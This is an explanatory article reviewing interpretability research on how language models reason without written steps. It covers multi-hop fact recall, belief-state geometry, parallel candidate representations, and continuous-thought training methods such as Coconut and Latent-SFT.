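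Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed with two invented facts because it stored them in the wrong order. If facts were stored in random layers, the first would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50% rather than at chance. They still tried to force the right order by training only layers 0–12 on the first facts and only layers 12–24 on the second, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

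The explanation from *Hopping Too Late* therefore isn't enough, at least for newly learned facts. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model's two representations of the bridge entity don't match. "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, while "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use Hay as an input. The vector that makes the model write "Hay" may not work for finding Hay's birthplace. Written reasoning avoids this problem because the model writes "Hay" as a token and then reads it back in. A model may have seen Scala in enough different contexts during its original training for the two representations to match better, which would fit the 20% result, but the researchers don't explain that difference.

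### Three and four hops

Models have improved since these tests. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt generated chains of real but unrelated facts. A two-hop question might be "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question is "What is the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Pushkin's age at death?" Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

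Few texts are likely to connect Pushkin with goldenrod, and Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. This makes shortcuts unlikely, although Greenblatt, unlike Yang and colleagues, didn't search training data for them.

The models had to answer immediately. In one version of the test, the prompt also contained filler tokens, which add positions but no layers. The filler was the same count to 300 used in the tests on sums.

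| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, reached 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

As with Gemini's results on sums, hidden reasoning may have raised these figures, because Google doesn't let users turn it off. But the unusual format Greenblatt used to prevent reasoning may have lowered them.

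With filler, Gemini's accuracy on three hops was 57% of its accuracy on two. If a fourth hop had reduced it by the same proportion, Gemini would have scored about 19%, well above chance. The actual drop was steeper, as expected if the pass runs out of layers. But the four-hop questions also tend to depend on harder facts, such as the day of the month on which an Oscar winner was born.

To separate the effect of the number of steps from the difficulty of recalling facts, Greenblatt also put a table for each hop into the prompt, such as a list of years with their Nobel Prize winners. Claude Opus 4.5 then only had to find the matching entries. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. A pass therefore has enough layers for four dependent steps if each step is a search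 through the prompt. Recalling a fact from the model's weights probably takes more layers, or works only in certain ones.

Training may matter as well as depth. Pan and colleagues cite work in which the data a model needed to learn k-hop reasoning grew exponentially with k. Long chains of unrelated facts are rare in ordinary text, so models get little training on them.

More recent models seem to have raised the limit again. GPT-6 Astra always got the question about Belgrade's airport right, which takes three steps: from the airport to Tesla, from "Tesla" to five letters, and from five to boron. But that is only one question, and counting the letters of a name is easier than recalling an obscure fact, so we can't tell from it how Astra would do on Greenblatt's three- and four-hop questions.

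### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that the final answer to a long chain of steps can be among the first to appear, whereas it would appear last if the model worked strictly in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops that the models answered correctly. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer first appeared at the last word of the question at around layer 4, on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at its own position at around layer 6. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer.

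A chain of steps can't produce its answer before completing the first step, so the early signal must have another source. Liu and colleagues propose that the model retrieves likely answers directly from the question's wording while the chain is still in progress, and that attention in later layers then selects the answer. They compare the early signal to intuition and describe the whole process as a superposition of reasoning paths.

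To test whether the early signal matters, they ran the question again with noise added to its subject, then inserted single vectors from that run into the normal one. In GPT-J, inserting them in early layers near the end of the question lowered the probability of the correct answer more than inserting them at the subject. In Llama 3, the stronger model, inserting them near the end had much less effect than inserting them at the subject. The early signal therefore seems to matter most when a model is bad at following the chain.

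Liu and colleagues chose questions by whether the model answered them correctly but, unlike Yang and colleagues, did not screen for entities that appear together. Part of the early signal may therefore come from a shortcut. In that case, the model would be using the shortcut and a chain of reasoning in parallel, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas.

### Does the model follow several bridge entities at once?

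In all of these studies, each question has one correct bridge entity. A model that gives weight to several candidates for it could carry them all through the second hop. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, argue that models do this. They asked Llama-2-13B for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers, the logit lens showed higher scores for yellow, brown and green. In later layers, the scores for the colours fell, and those for the letters y, b and g rose in the same order.

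They model the second hop as a fixed matrix that turns a list of scores for possible bridge entities into a list of scores for possible answers. Suppose yellow has a score of 6, brown 3 and green 2. A matrix that sends each colour to its first letter gives y a score of 6, b 3 and g 2 in a single multiplication. If blue also had a score of 1, b would get 3 + 1 = 4. One lookup can therefore handle several candidates without separate copies of the circuit. This works because the candidates all belong to one question, so the model doesn't have to track which colour each point came from. It would have to track this for two separate questions, such as those about neon and carbon.

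Shalev and colleagues used 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. At each layer, they recorded the logit-lens scores of 117 countries. They fitted a linear regression to predict the possible answers' last-layer scores from these country scores, and tested it on held-out questions. From about two thirds of the way through the model, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average, and 86% for calling codes in Llama-2-13B. In the middle layers, the country scores predicted the output better on average than the answers' own scores did.

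But the regression would also fit well if the model followed only one country per question. "France" and "Paris" would both score high in questions about people born in France and low in other questions. Across thousands of questions, one score would predict the other, even though no pass contained two candidates.

In a second test, the researchers examined the runners-up. For each question, they sorted the countries by score and put the matching answers in the same order. Averaged over the questions, the two lists lined up closely for the top ten countries. This is better evidence, but averaging causes a problem here too. The averaged lists would also line up even if the model followed only one country per question, provided the logit lens sometimes ranked that country second or third.

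A person's name might also suggest the country and the answer separately. The questions come from a dataset called Compositional Celebrities, and Yang and colleagues found that in 85% of its questions, the person and the answer appear together in at least one document of a single large training corpus. Shalev and colleagues reduce this concern by applying their regressions to 100 invented names, which no text could have linked to any answer. The country scores still explained over 30% of the variation on average. But an invented name that sounds Italian could bring up both Italy and Rome without one leading to the other.

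They also asked for the colour of celebrities' favourite fruits, which the model is unlikely to know. Scores for fruits explained 45% of the variation in scores for colours. Parallel candidates are perhaps most natural here, since nothing in the question makes one fruit more likely than another.

None of these tests changes the model's internal state, and Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't show direct causality. They cite two earlier studies in which strengthening an intermediate answer inside a model affected its final answer. Together with the swap from Texas to California, those studies are good evidence that the main bridge entity affects the final answer, but they don't show that the runners-up do.

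One could test the runners-up with the banana question. If suppressing "yellow" in the middle layers makes the model answer "b", "brown" may already have been available as an alternative, or the model may have started using it only after the change. Suppressing only "brown" would help distinguish these explanations. If that lowers the probability of "b" but leaves "green" and "g" unchanged, the model was already computing the second hop for "brown" in the original pass.

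The closest existing result is ambiguous. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model named the capitals of other states. Representations of those states may already have been weakly active, but the model would also have named other capitals if it represented only that the answer should be a state capital.

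## Does a model keep several candidates open before it settles on one?

The studies of multi-step questions don't establish whether runner-up bridge entities affect a model's answer. But pretraining generally favors keeping several possibilities open, because cross-entropy loss is very large when the text continues in a way the model has already ruled out.

### Tracking a hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. The source's three hidden states, Zero, One and Random, are named after the step it is about to take. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which step comes next, so at first each state has a probability of 1/3.

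Suppose the first digit is a 1. The source can't have been in Zero. In One it was certain to write a 1, and in Random it had a 50% chance of doing so. Multiplying these by 1/3 gives 1/3 for One and 1/6 for Random, and dividing by their sum gives 2/3 and 1/3. The source has since moved on by a step, from One to Random or from Random to Zero, so the new probabilities are 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero. In general,

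new P(state j) = Σᵢ P(state i) · P(digit, move to j | state i) / P(digit).

| Digits so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

A model that settled on Zero after "1, 0" would assign 100% probability to another 0. The next token is 1 half the time, and the model's loss would then be infinite.

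The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but not for the one after it. After "1, 0, 1", the source always produces a random digit and then a 0. After "1, 0", the chance of a 0 two digits later is only 1/4. A recurrent network carries a single state forward, so that state has to encode this difference. A transformer could recompute it from the earlier digits, so it isn't obvious that a transformer's vectors would contain it.

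### Belief states in small transformers

A belief state is a list of probabilities for the hidden states. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a three-state source named Mess3, whose possible belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the model's final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the correct belief states. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal, including for inputs not used in the fit. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every vector to the centre of the triangle.

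The fractal alone doesn't show that the model tracks hidden states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that for Mess3, a linear map can convert the next-token probabilities into the belief state. A vector that held only those probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal.

A better test uses a second source, which generates two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the model's representations of these states with the distances between the true belief states, and found a close match (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The match with distances between next-digit predictions was much worse (R² = 0.31). So the model keeps distinctions that it doesn't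 need for the next token. But no single layer contained the full set of belief states. The researchers recovered it only by joining the vectors from all the layers at a position.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 update their belief states, which the earlier work had not tested. In the update rule above, each belief state depends on the one before, and a single attention layer can't run that rule step by step. Instead, attention starts from the average probabilities and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. The corrections shrink with distance. For one version of the source, each step back multiplies a token's weight by about 0.55. The resulting sums form a fractal with a different shape from that of the correct belief states,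 and the MLP then turns them into something close to those states.

This shows how a vector can encode a distribution over candidates without the model having worked out the consequences of each one. The network gets a list of probabilities by adding up evidence about the source's present state, and at no point assumes that the source was in one particular state and works out what would follow.

### Several belief states in one vector

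A model may have to be uncertain about several things at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token encodes the outputs of five independent hidden processes running in parallel. Two numbers can describe what is known about each process, for a total of ten. Tracking every combination of the processes' states separately would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers.

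The trained transformers used the more compact form. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their vectors, compared with the 135 that the full list of combinations would need. Each process had its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. Larger networks gave a similar result, even though their vectors had 480 numbers, more than enough for the full list.

This is a clear case of one vector tracking five unrelated processes in parallel, though the network was trained on nothing else. Here too, the belief about each process is equivalent to a prediction of its part of the next token.

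The ten-dimensional form can't record which possibilities go together. Suppose a garbled question is equally likely to be about neon and a spider or about carbon and an ant. Separate lists would give 50% to each element and 50% to each animal, which implies a 25% chance of neon with an ant. To see how networks handle linked possibilities, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. A token might then carry information about all five processes or about none, which linked the correct beliefs about them. The networks still learned the ten-dimensional form first, at every noise level, and added dimensions only later in training.

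### Belief states in language models

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with long strings of letters, such as "F Q V F Q", from 40 artificial sources. They had designed 30 of these sources for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. After about 15,000 letters, a linear map could recover the belief state from the residual stream, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

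The researchers then edited the vectors at the last ten positions to encode a different belief state. This moved the models' predictions toward those the new belief state implies, but inserting a random belief state did not. Edits in the final third of the layers worked best. When the edits were in early layers, later layers often erased the change and restored the original prediction, presumably by recomputing it from the rest of the prompt.

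The high R² values overstate how well the models track the sources. For several sources, the map also worked surprisingly well on strings in which each letter depended only on the previous one, or on none. The largest model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a program that uses only the last three to five letters. Changing a belief state also changes the next-token prediction it contains, so the edits don't show that the models use anything beyond that prediction. Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the extra information affects later tokens.

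Ordinary text has no known list of hidden states to compare a model with, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created text that does. Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its internal vectors in one of eight directions. About every 20 tokens, the program switched to a neighbouring direction, as if moving around a ring. A smaller model trained only on this text could identify the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the full process and 12.5% for guessing.

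The fit to the ideal observer's probabilities was much looser than in the artificial sources, with an R² of 0.49. A model trained on text in which the program jumped between directions at random still reached 0.41. So most of the fit comes from recognizing the current direction from the words, and only a little from learning which direction tends to follow which.

Researchers looking for belief states in existing language models have found even less. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for groups of features arranged like the triangle above, or its equivalent in more dimensions. It found only one group where both prediction tests and interventions supported a belief state. Features can also form such a shape if each covers a different range of contexts, with no mixture of candidates in any context.

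### Sentences with two readings

Ambiguous sentences offer a more natural test, because a reader can name the candidates. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" may be what the politician signed, so a comma could come next, or it may start the main clause, so "was" could come next. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, handle such sentences.

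They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affected the balance between the two continuations. Many features in early layers only detected particular words, such as "the", but some in later layers represented grammar. Features for objects shifted the balance towards the comma, and features for subjects shifted it towards "was". A third group marked places where a clause could end, which is after "bill" in the first reading and after "signed" in the second.

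Pythia normally gave the comma a higher probability than "was". The researchers turned off the object features at "bill", turned up the subject features there, and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" to "signed". These changes made "was" more likely than the comma. Altering the same number of random features had no effect. In sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", Pythia gave "was" a higher probability than a full stop, and the opposite changes reversed that order too.

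In the unaltered runs, on average, more than half of the features for each reading were active. If each sentence had activated only one reading's features, the two averages could not have added up to more than 100%, so at least some sentences must have activated features for both readings in the same pass, though perhaps not at the same word.

A probe trained to predict grammatical relations from the vectors also gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer but the last, where the probe worked poorly. This is weaker evidence, because the probabilities could reflect the probe's uncertainty rather than the model's. Still, the second reading seems to last much longer than the runner-up token did in Soft Thinking, perhaps because ambiguous sentences appear throughout models' training data.

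Hanna and Mueller selected these features by estimating how the output would change if they set each one to zero in the unaltered run. The weaker reading's features therefore affect the prediction, rather than only recording probabilities, even when the other reading wins. They make a continuation that fits their own reading more likely. But that continuation is a single token, and getting from "this is a subject" to "a verb may follow" takes very little computation.

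The features also explain only part of the behaviour. On a scale where 1 means that the selected features reproduce the full model's preference, they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", Gemma could usually answer whether the boy had fed the chicken, but changing the grammar features had little effect on its answers, so the model doesn't seem to use them later. Hanna and Mueller therefore distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognizing that there is one, and they found evidence only of the first.

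### Candidate rhymes

Candidates can also affect more than the next word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote this line, features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

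When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", which TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes as the model's next top choice. When they suppressed the rhyme features instead, it ended in "jaguar". The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features had helped produce "like", and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit".

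The plan seems to be stored at the line break, because changing the features at other positions had no effect. In 25 other poems, inserting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

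The couplet is good evidence of candidate superposition because two possible endings were active at the same position in a single run. "Habit" was clearly active before the researchers suppressed anything, which was not the case for the other state capitals in the Dallas test.

It is less clear whether the model had worked out what "habit" would require. A line that led to "habit" appeared only after the researchers suppressed "rabbit". The model also writes the line over several passes, so it could choose most of the words after settling on one candidate. As with "brown" in the banana question, a direct test would be to suppress only "habit" and check whether the original line became more or less likely.

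### In which layers do the alternatives drop out?

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) measured, without choosing candidates in advance, how a model's state narrows from layer to layer. They ran six open models with up to about 8 billion parameters on 1,024 passages each. For every passage, they recorded the residual stream at the last position after each layer, and called the final vector the passage's endpoint. They compared each intermediate vector with its own endpoint and with the other 1,023, and counted any endpoint closer than its own as a competitor.

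After the first layer, the average vector was already closer to its own endpoint than to the average alternative. Part of this early difference comes from the last word of the input. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of endpoints from passages with the same last word were still competitors after the first layer, compared with 6% of endpoints from passages with a different last word.

By straight-line distance, five of the six models kept hundreds of competitors long after that, through much of their depth, and then the number fell sharply. Gemma-7B narrowed them down earlier. By direction alone, the number often began to fall sooner. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the middle layers turned the vector toward its endpoint while the distance between them hardly changed. So the layer at which a model settles on one candidate depends on both the model and the measure.

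A small, steady turn toward the endpoint can remove almost all the competitors within a few layers, so a sharp fall in their number doesn't have to mean that the model suddenly rejects hundreds of options. Mudarisov and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the endpoints are spread evenly in all directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector perpendicular to its own endpoint would have about half of the 1,023 alternatives as competitors. A cosine similarity of 0.016 with the endpoint would leave about 160, and 0.047 would leave one or two.

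Even as the set of competitors shrank, some endpoints joined it from one layer to the next when measured by direction, especially in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a vector moves in a straight line toward its endpoint, so the layers must sometimes reverse earlier comparisons. They caution that this doesn't establish that the model is searching, though it resembles a search that drops some options and takes up others. A competitor is only the final vector of some other passage, and the model may never have represented it as a possible answer. The study also did not test whether competitors affect the output.

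The hundreds of competitors therefore shouldn't be counted as hundreds of candidates. For ordinary text, the best evidence is for two candidates in one pass, and it comes from the ambiguous sentences and the couplet. Pythia-70m has only six layers, so even a reading that lasts through nearly all of them lasts for few layers by the standards of larger models. The evidence for more candidates, such as the ten countries in the questions about celebrities, comes mainly from averages over many prompts. To count them in a single run, researchers would have to suppress the third, fourth and fifth candidates one at a time and check whether each change affects only the continuation that depends on that candidate.

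## Do models trained to reason in vectors explore several paths at once?

Ordinary language models handle blends badly, perhaps because next-token training teaches them to commit to one token. A model trained to pass vectors to itself doesn't have to choose one token at each step, so it might learn to follow several lines of reasoning at once.

### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"). At each step, the model takes its last layer's vector, called a continuous thought, as its next input, instead of picking a token and feeding that token's vector back in. The paper used the smallest GPT-2, in which a written token is one of about 50,000 options and so carries less than 16 bits of information, while a continuous thought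 consists of 768 numbers.

Each continuous thought takes its own forward pass, so a chain of them adds serial depth, just as written reasoning does. The model works on several paths in parallel only if one thought can hold several partial solutions and the next pass extends them all.

Training begins with ordinary written solutions. Each later stage replaces one more written step, starting from the first, with one or two vectors, until only vectors remain between the question and the answer. The loss counts only the text after the vectors, so a vector doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained with vectors from the start, the model did no better than one trained on questions and answers alone.

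The ProsQA dataset was created to test search, using questions about invented categories. Each question lists statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and asks which of two categories Alex belongs to. The statements form a graph with many dead ends, and only one of the two categories can be reached from Alex.

Hao and colleagues made the model switch to writing after a chosen number of thoughts, and recorded the probability of each category it might name first. In one example, four categories applied directly to Alex. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 33%, to "lempus", one of the four. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of the four. They compare this to breadth-first search, which extends every branch by one step before going deeper. However, the model can attend to the whole question in every pass, so the second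 pass may have found "rorpus" without using anything stored in the first thought.

### A graph search in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can do a breadth-first search with continuous thoughts. In their construction, each node of the graph has its own direction uᵥ, perpendicular to all the others, and the thought after k steps is

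tₖ = (1/√|Vₖ|) · Σ uᵥ,

where the sum runs over Vₖ, the set of nodes reachable from the start in at most k steps.

Take a graph with seven nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E, E→F and G→E. The question is whether F or G can be reached from A.

| Thought | Nodes it contains | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

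The second thought comes from the first as follows:

1. The first layer copies the two ends of each edge into the vector at that edge's position in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the thought attends to every edge whose starting node it contains. A, B and C match five edges, and E→F and G→E get almost no attention.
3. Attention adds the end points of those five edges to the thought: B and C from A, D from B, and D and E from C.
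4. The MLP removes faint traces of other nodes and evens out the weights, since D arrived twice.

After the third thought, the model compares the two candidates. F has a weight of 0.41 and G has none, so the answer is F.

Written reasoning visits one node at a time. If it happens to go to C and then E, it also needs only three steps. If it starts with B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back, following five edges in total. In general, the vector construction needs as many thoughts as there are steps in the longest of the shortest paths between nodes. In the best known result for written reasoning in a transformer of fixed depth, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of nodes. If a graph has 100 nodes and the longest of its shortest paths has 10 steps, that means 10 thoughts compared with on the order of 10,000 tokens. But Zhu and colleagues don't prove that written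 reasoning needs that many, and they leave a lower bound to future work.

In this construction, the model uses a single vector to do several lookups in one pass. The lookups can share a circuit because their results can be pooled, as with the banana's possible colours. The thought contains a set of nodes but not the paths to them, so it doesn't record whether the search reached D through B or through C. It couldn't keep two searches apart either. If the search started from A and G together, E could have come from either one, much as the atomic numbers in a blend of "neon" and "carbon" could belong to either prompt.

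Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to reason in vectors on ProsQA questions that take three or four steps, and it answered nearly all of them correctly. The same architecture trained to write out its steps got about 75% right, and a 12-layer version got 83%, where guessing would get 50%. If each vector had held only the most likely node, the model would probably have made many of the same mistakes as the networks that wrote out their steps, so its higher accuracy is indirect evidence that it used the alternatives.

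Its attention also resembled the construction's. When it produced the first thought, edges from reachable nodes got an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth thought, edges from reachable nodes averaged only 0.29, but those on the correct path averaged 2.23. So the trained model searches broadly at first and then increasingly favours one path, whereas the construction keeps all the weights equal.

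### Why training leaves several nodes in the vector

The model learns to put more than one node in each thought, even though its training data showed only one correct path per question. A follow-up paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), explains why. It analyses a simplified second layer with one adjustable number, μ, which sets how strongly the layer adds the nodes reachable by one edge from those already in the thought.

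In the example, D has two parents in the first thought (B and C) and E has one (C), so D's score is 2 × 0.58μ and E's is 0.58μ. If μ is zero, the model ignores the edges. If μ is 10, the softmax makes D about 320 times as probable as E, and the search gives almost no weight to the branch that leads to F. D gets this advantage only because more edges lead to it, regardless of whether it leads to the answer.

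Training changes μ at a rate proportional to

(parents of the correct next node) − (average number of parents of the nodes the model predicts),

where only parents in the current thought count, and the average uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose training used only this graph, with the labels shuffled to prevent memorization. The correct next node is E, with one parent. At μ = 0 the average is 0.70, so μ rises. As it rises, the model gives more probability to nodes with many parents, and the average reaches 1 when μ is about 1.15. Growth then stops, with D only about twice as probable as E, so both stay in the thought.

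If the correct node has more parents than any other, nothing stops μ from growing. The same happens with a loss that rewards the model's total probability on all reachable nodes. That loss counts every branch as correct, but a model can satisfy it by putting all its probability on one of them.

The analysis simplifies the transformer by using attention without a softmax, and it assumes that the first layer already copies the edges and that earlier thoughts are already correct. To check it, Zhu and colleagues trained a full two-layer transformer and measured how much higher its attention scores were for edges at the front of the search than for other edges. The gap rose to about 60 and then levelled off, as predicted, but kept rising with a version of the other loss. However, the gap doesn't measure how evenly the model divides its attention among the branches at the front, which determines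 whether they all survive.

### What happens without the vectors?

The results that Hao and colleagues published with Coconut already gave a reason to doubt that GPT-2 needed its continuous thoughts for ProsQA. They had also trained versions that went through the same stages without them:

| What GPT-2 trained on | School mathematics (GSM8k) | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
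| Questions and answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| The same stages, with identical pause tokens as the thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| The same stages, with nothing replacing the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, almost all the improvement came from removing the written steps in stages, and the vectors added at most 1.5 points. On mathematics, the vectors added at least 10 points.

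Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by removing the vectors from models that had already learned to use Coconut and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. Fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 99.0% both with and without the vectors. Three newer models with up to 1.7 billion parameters lost at most one percentage point when the vectors were removed.

They also used the logit lens to track what the model ranked highest at each step. A GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning ranked the correct next node highest until the last step, when the final answer moved to the top. In the Coconut version, the final answer ranked highest even before the first thought, so the model had evidently computed it while processing the question and then carried it forward. The vectors may still matter for a few hard cases, since the model answered 17 of 500 questions correctly only with them.

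The researchers call this a shortcut. The questions may have a flaw that lets the model pick the right category without following the graph. Or the model may really be searching through three to six steps within one pass, which GPT-2's 12 layers might allow. In that case, the staged training would have taught the model to do this, and the result would be evidence for parallel or multi-step work inside a pass, though not for superposition in continuous thoughts.

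Models trained from scratch behaved very differently. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the vectors from a two-layer model, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, and three runs averaged 96.0% with vectors and 30.9% without. Both scores without vectors are below the 50% expected from guessing between the two candidates, so removing the vectors seems to have disrupted the model as well as deprived it of information. It had been trained to name the first node of the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on. With no vectors, it may therefore have named some other node.

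In these models, the logit lens showed probability on both the correct next node and neighbours that led nowhere, in proportions that changed from step to step. This was also true when the model had first learned to write out its reasoning, so training on single tokens doesn't always prevent superposition.

### Width and depth

The construction gives each node its own direction, so it needs a wide vector. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this with models of about 15 million parameters each, trading width for depth. The figures are averages over three runs:

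| Layers | Width | With vectors | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The wide, shallow models did best and depended most on their vectors. Extra layers didn't make up for a narrow vector. At a width of 64, going from 2 to 12 layers raised accuracy only from 64.9% to 68.3%, while widening the two-layer model to 384 raised it to 91.6%.

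This fits the theory reasonably well. The models had a vocabulary of 40 tokens, and the construction stores three copies of each token's direction, so it needs 120 numbers plus some for positions. Directions that are only nearly perpendicular could fit in fewer numbers, but they would interfere with each other. Width may also help for other reasons. For example, a narrow model has smaller attention heads, which makes it harder to pick out the right edges even when following a single path.

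### The three to four paths in Latent-SFT

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, report superposition in pretrained models, where Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found none. They argue that Coconut's vectors are too different from the token vectors that a pretrained model's first layer normally receives. Their method, Latent-SFT, therefore uses weighted averages of token vectors, as Soft Thinking does, but trains the model to produce and use them.

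In the first phase of training, a copy of the model reads a written solution and, after every two or four tokens, compresses the solution so far into one mixture of tokens. The copy learns to make mixtures from which the language model can reconstruct the rest of the solution. In the second phase, the model learns to produce these mixtures itself from the question alone. Random noise in the target mixtures keeps the model from memorizing them.

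Llama-3.2-1B solved 52.4% of a set of school mathematics problems with Latent-SFT, using about 13 steps per problem. It solved 49.4% with written reasoning, using about 70 tokens per problem, and 23.1% with Coconut. Latent-SFT's score fell to 41.1% when it used the last layer's raw vectors. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Latent-SFT also beat written reasoning on harder problems, scoring 79.8% against 73.8% on one test. But Deng and colleagues capped all reasoning at about 4,000 tokens, which puts written reasoning at a greater disadvantage.

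To look for parallel paths, they had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem. At every latent step, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to each solution's tokens for that step. They took the geometric mean over the steps and converted the results into shares Pₘ that sum to 1. The effective number of paths is then

N = exp(−Σ Pₘ ln Pₘ).

N is 1 when one path has all the evidence and 4 when four paths have equal shares. If three paths have means of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, their shares are 57%, 29% and 14%, and N is 2.6. Deng and colleagues count any N above 1.7 as parallel reasoning, which is about the value for a 78% to 22% split between two paths. N exceeded 1.7 on most problems, and its average was between three and four.

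The measure can be high without any parallel reasoning. It depends only on the paths' relative scores, so four paths with a mean probability of 0.001 each also give N = 4, even though the model assigns almost no probability to any of them. The measure also understates a consistent preference for one path. In the example with three paths, the first is typically twice as probable as the second at each step. Over six steps, the first path becomes 64 times as probable as the second, and applying the formula to whole paths gives N = 1.09.

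The solutions also overlap. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 and then 4 more, and she sells the rest for $2 each. To find her earnings, one can subtract 3 and 4 from 16 and double the result, or add 3 and 4, subtract 7 from 16, and double that. Both solutions contain 16, 3, 4, 2 and 18, so the probability of any of these numbers can count as evidence for both.

The mixtures as a whole probably help the model solve problems. The same Llama model, trained by another method to answer without intermediate steps, solved only 19.8% of them. But the mixtures could help by compressing a single solution. Deng and colleagues found that a mixture usually contains more than one token from the same written solution, as compression would produce. Their path measure reads probabilities without changing them, so it can't show that the second or third path affects the answer. Deleting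 the tokens of the second or third path from the mixtures, while keeping those of the first, would test this.

### Step-by-step vectors in CODI

CODI, another method for training models to reason in vectors, uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning, while the student produces a fixed number of vectors before answering. Training makes the student's internal state more like the teacher's. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the aim as giving the vectors the step-by-step structure of the written reasoning.

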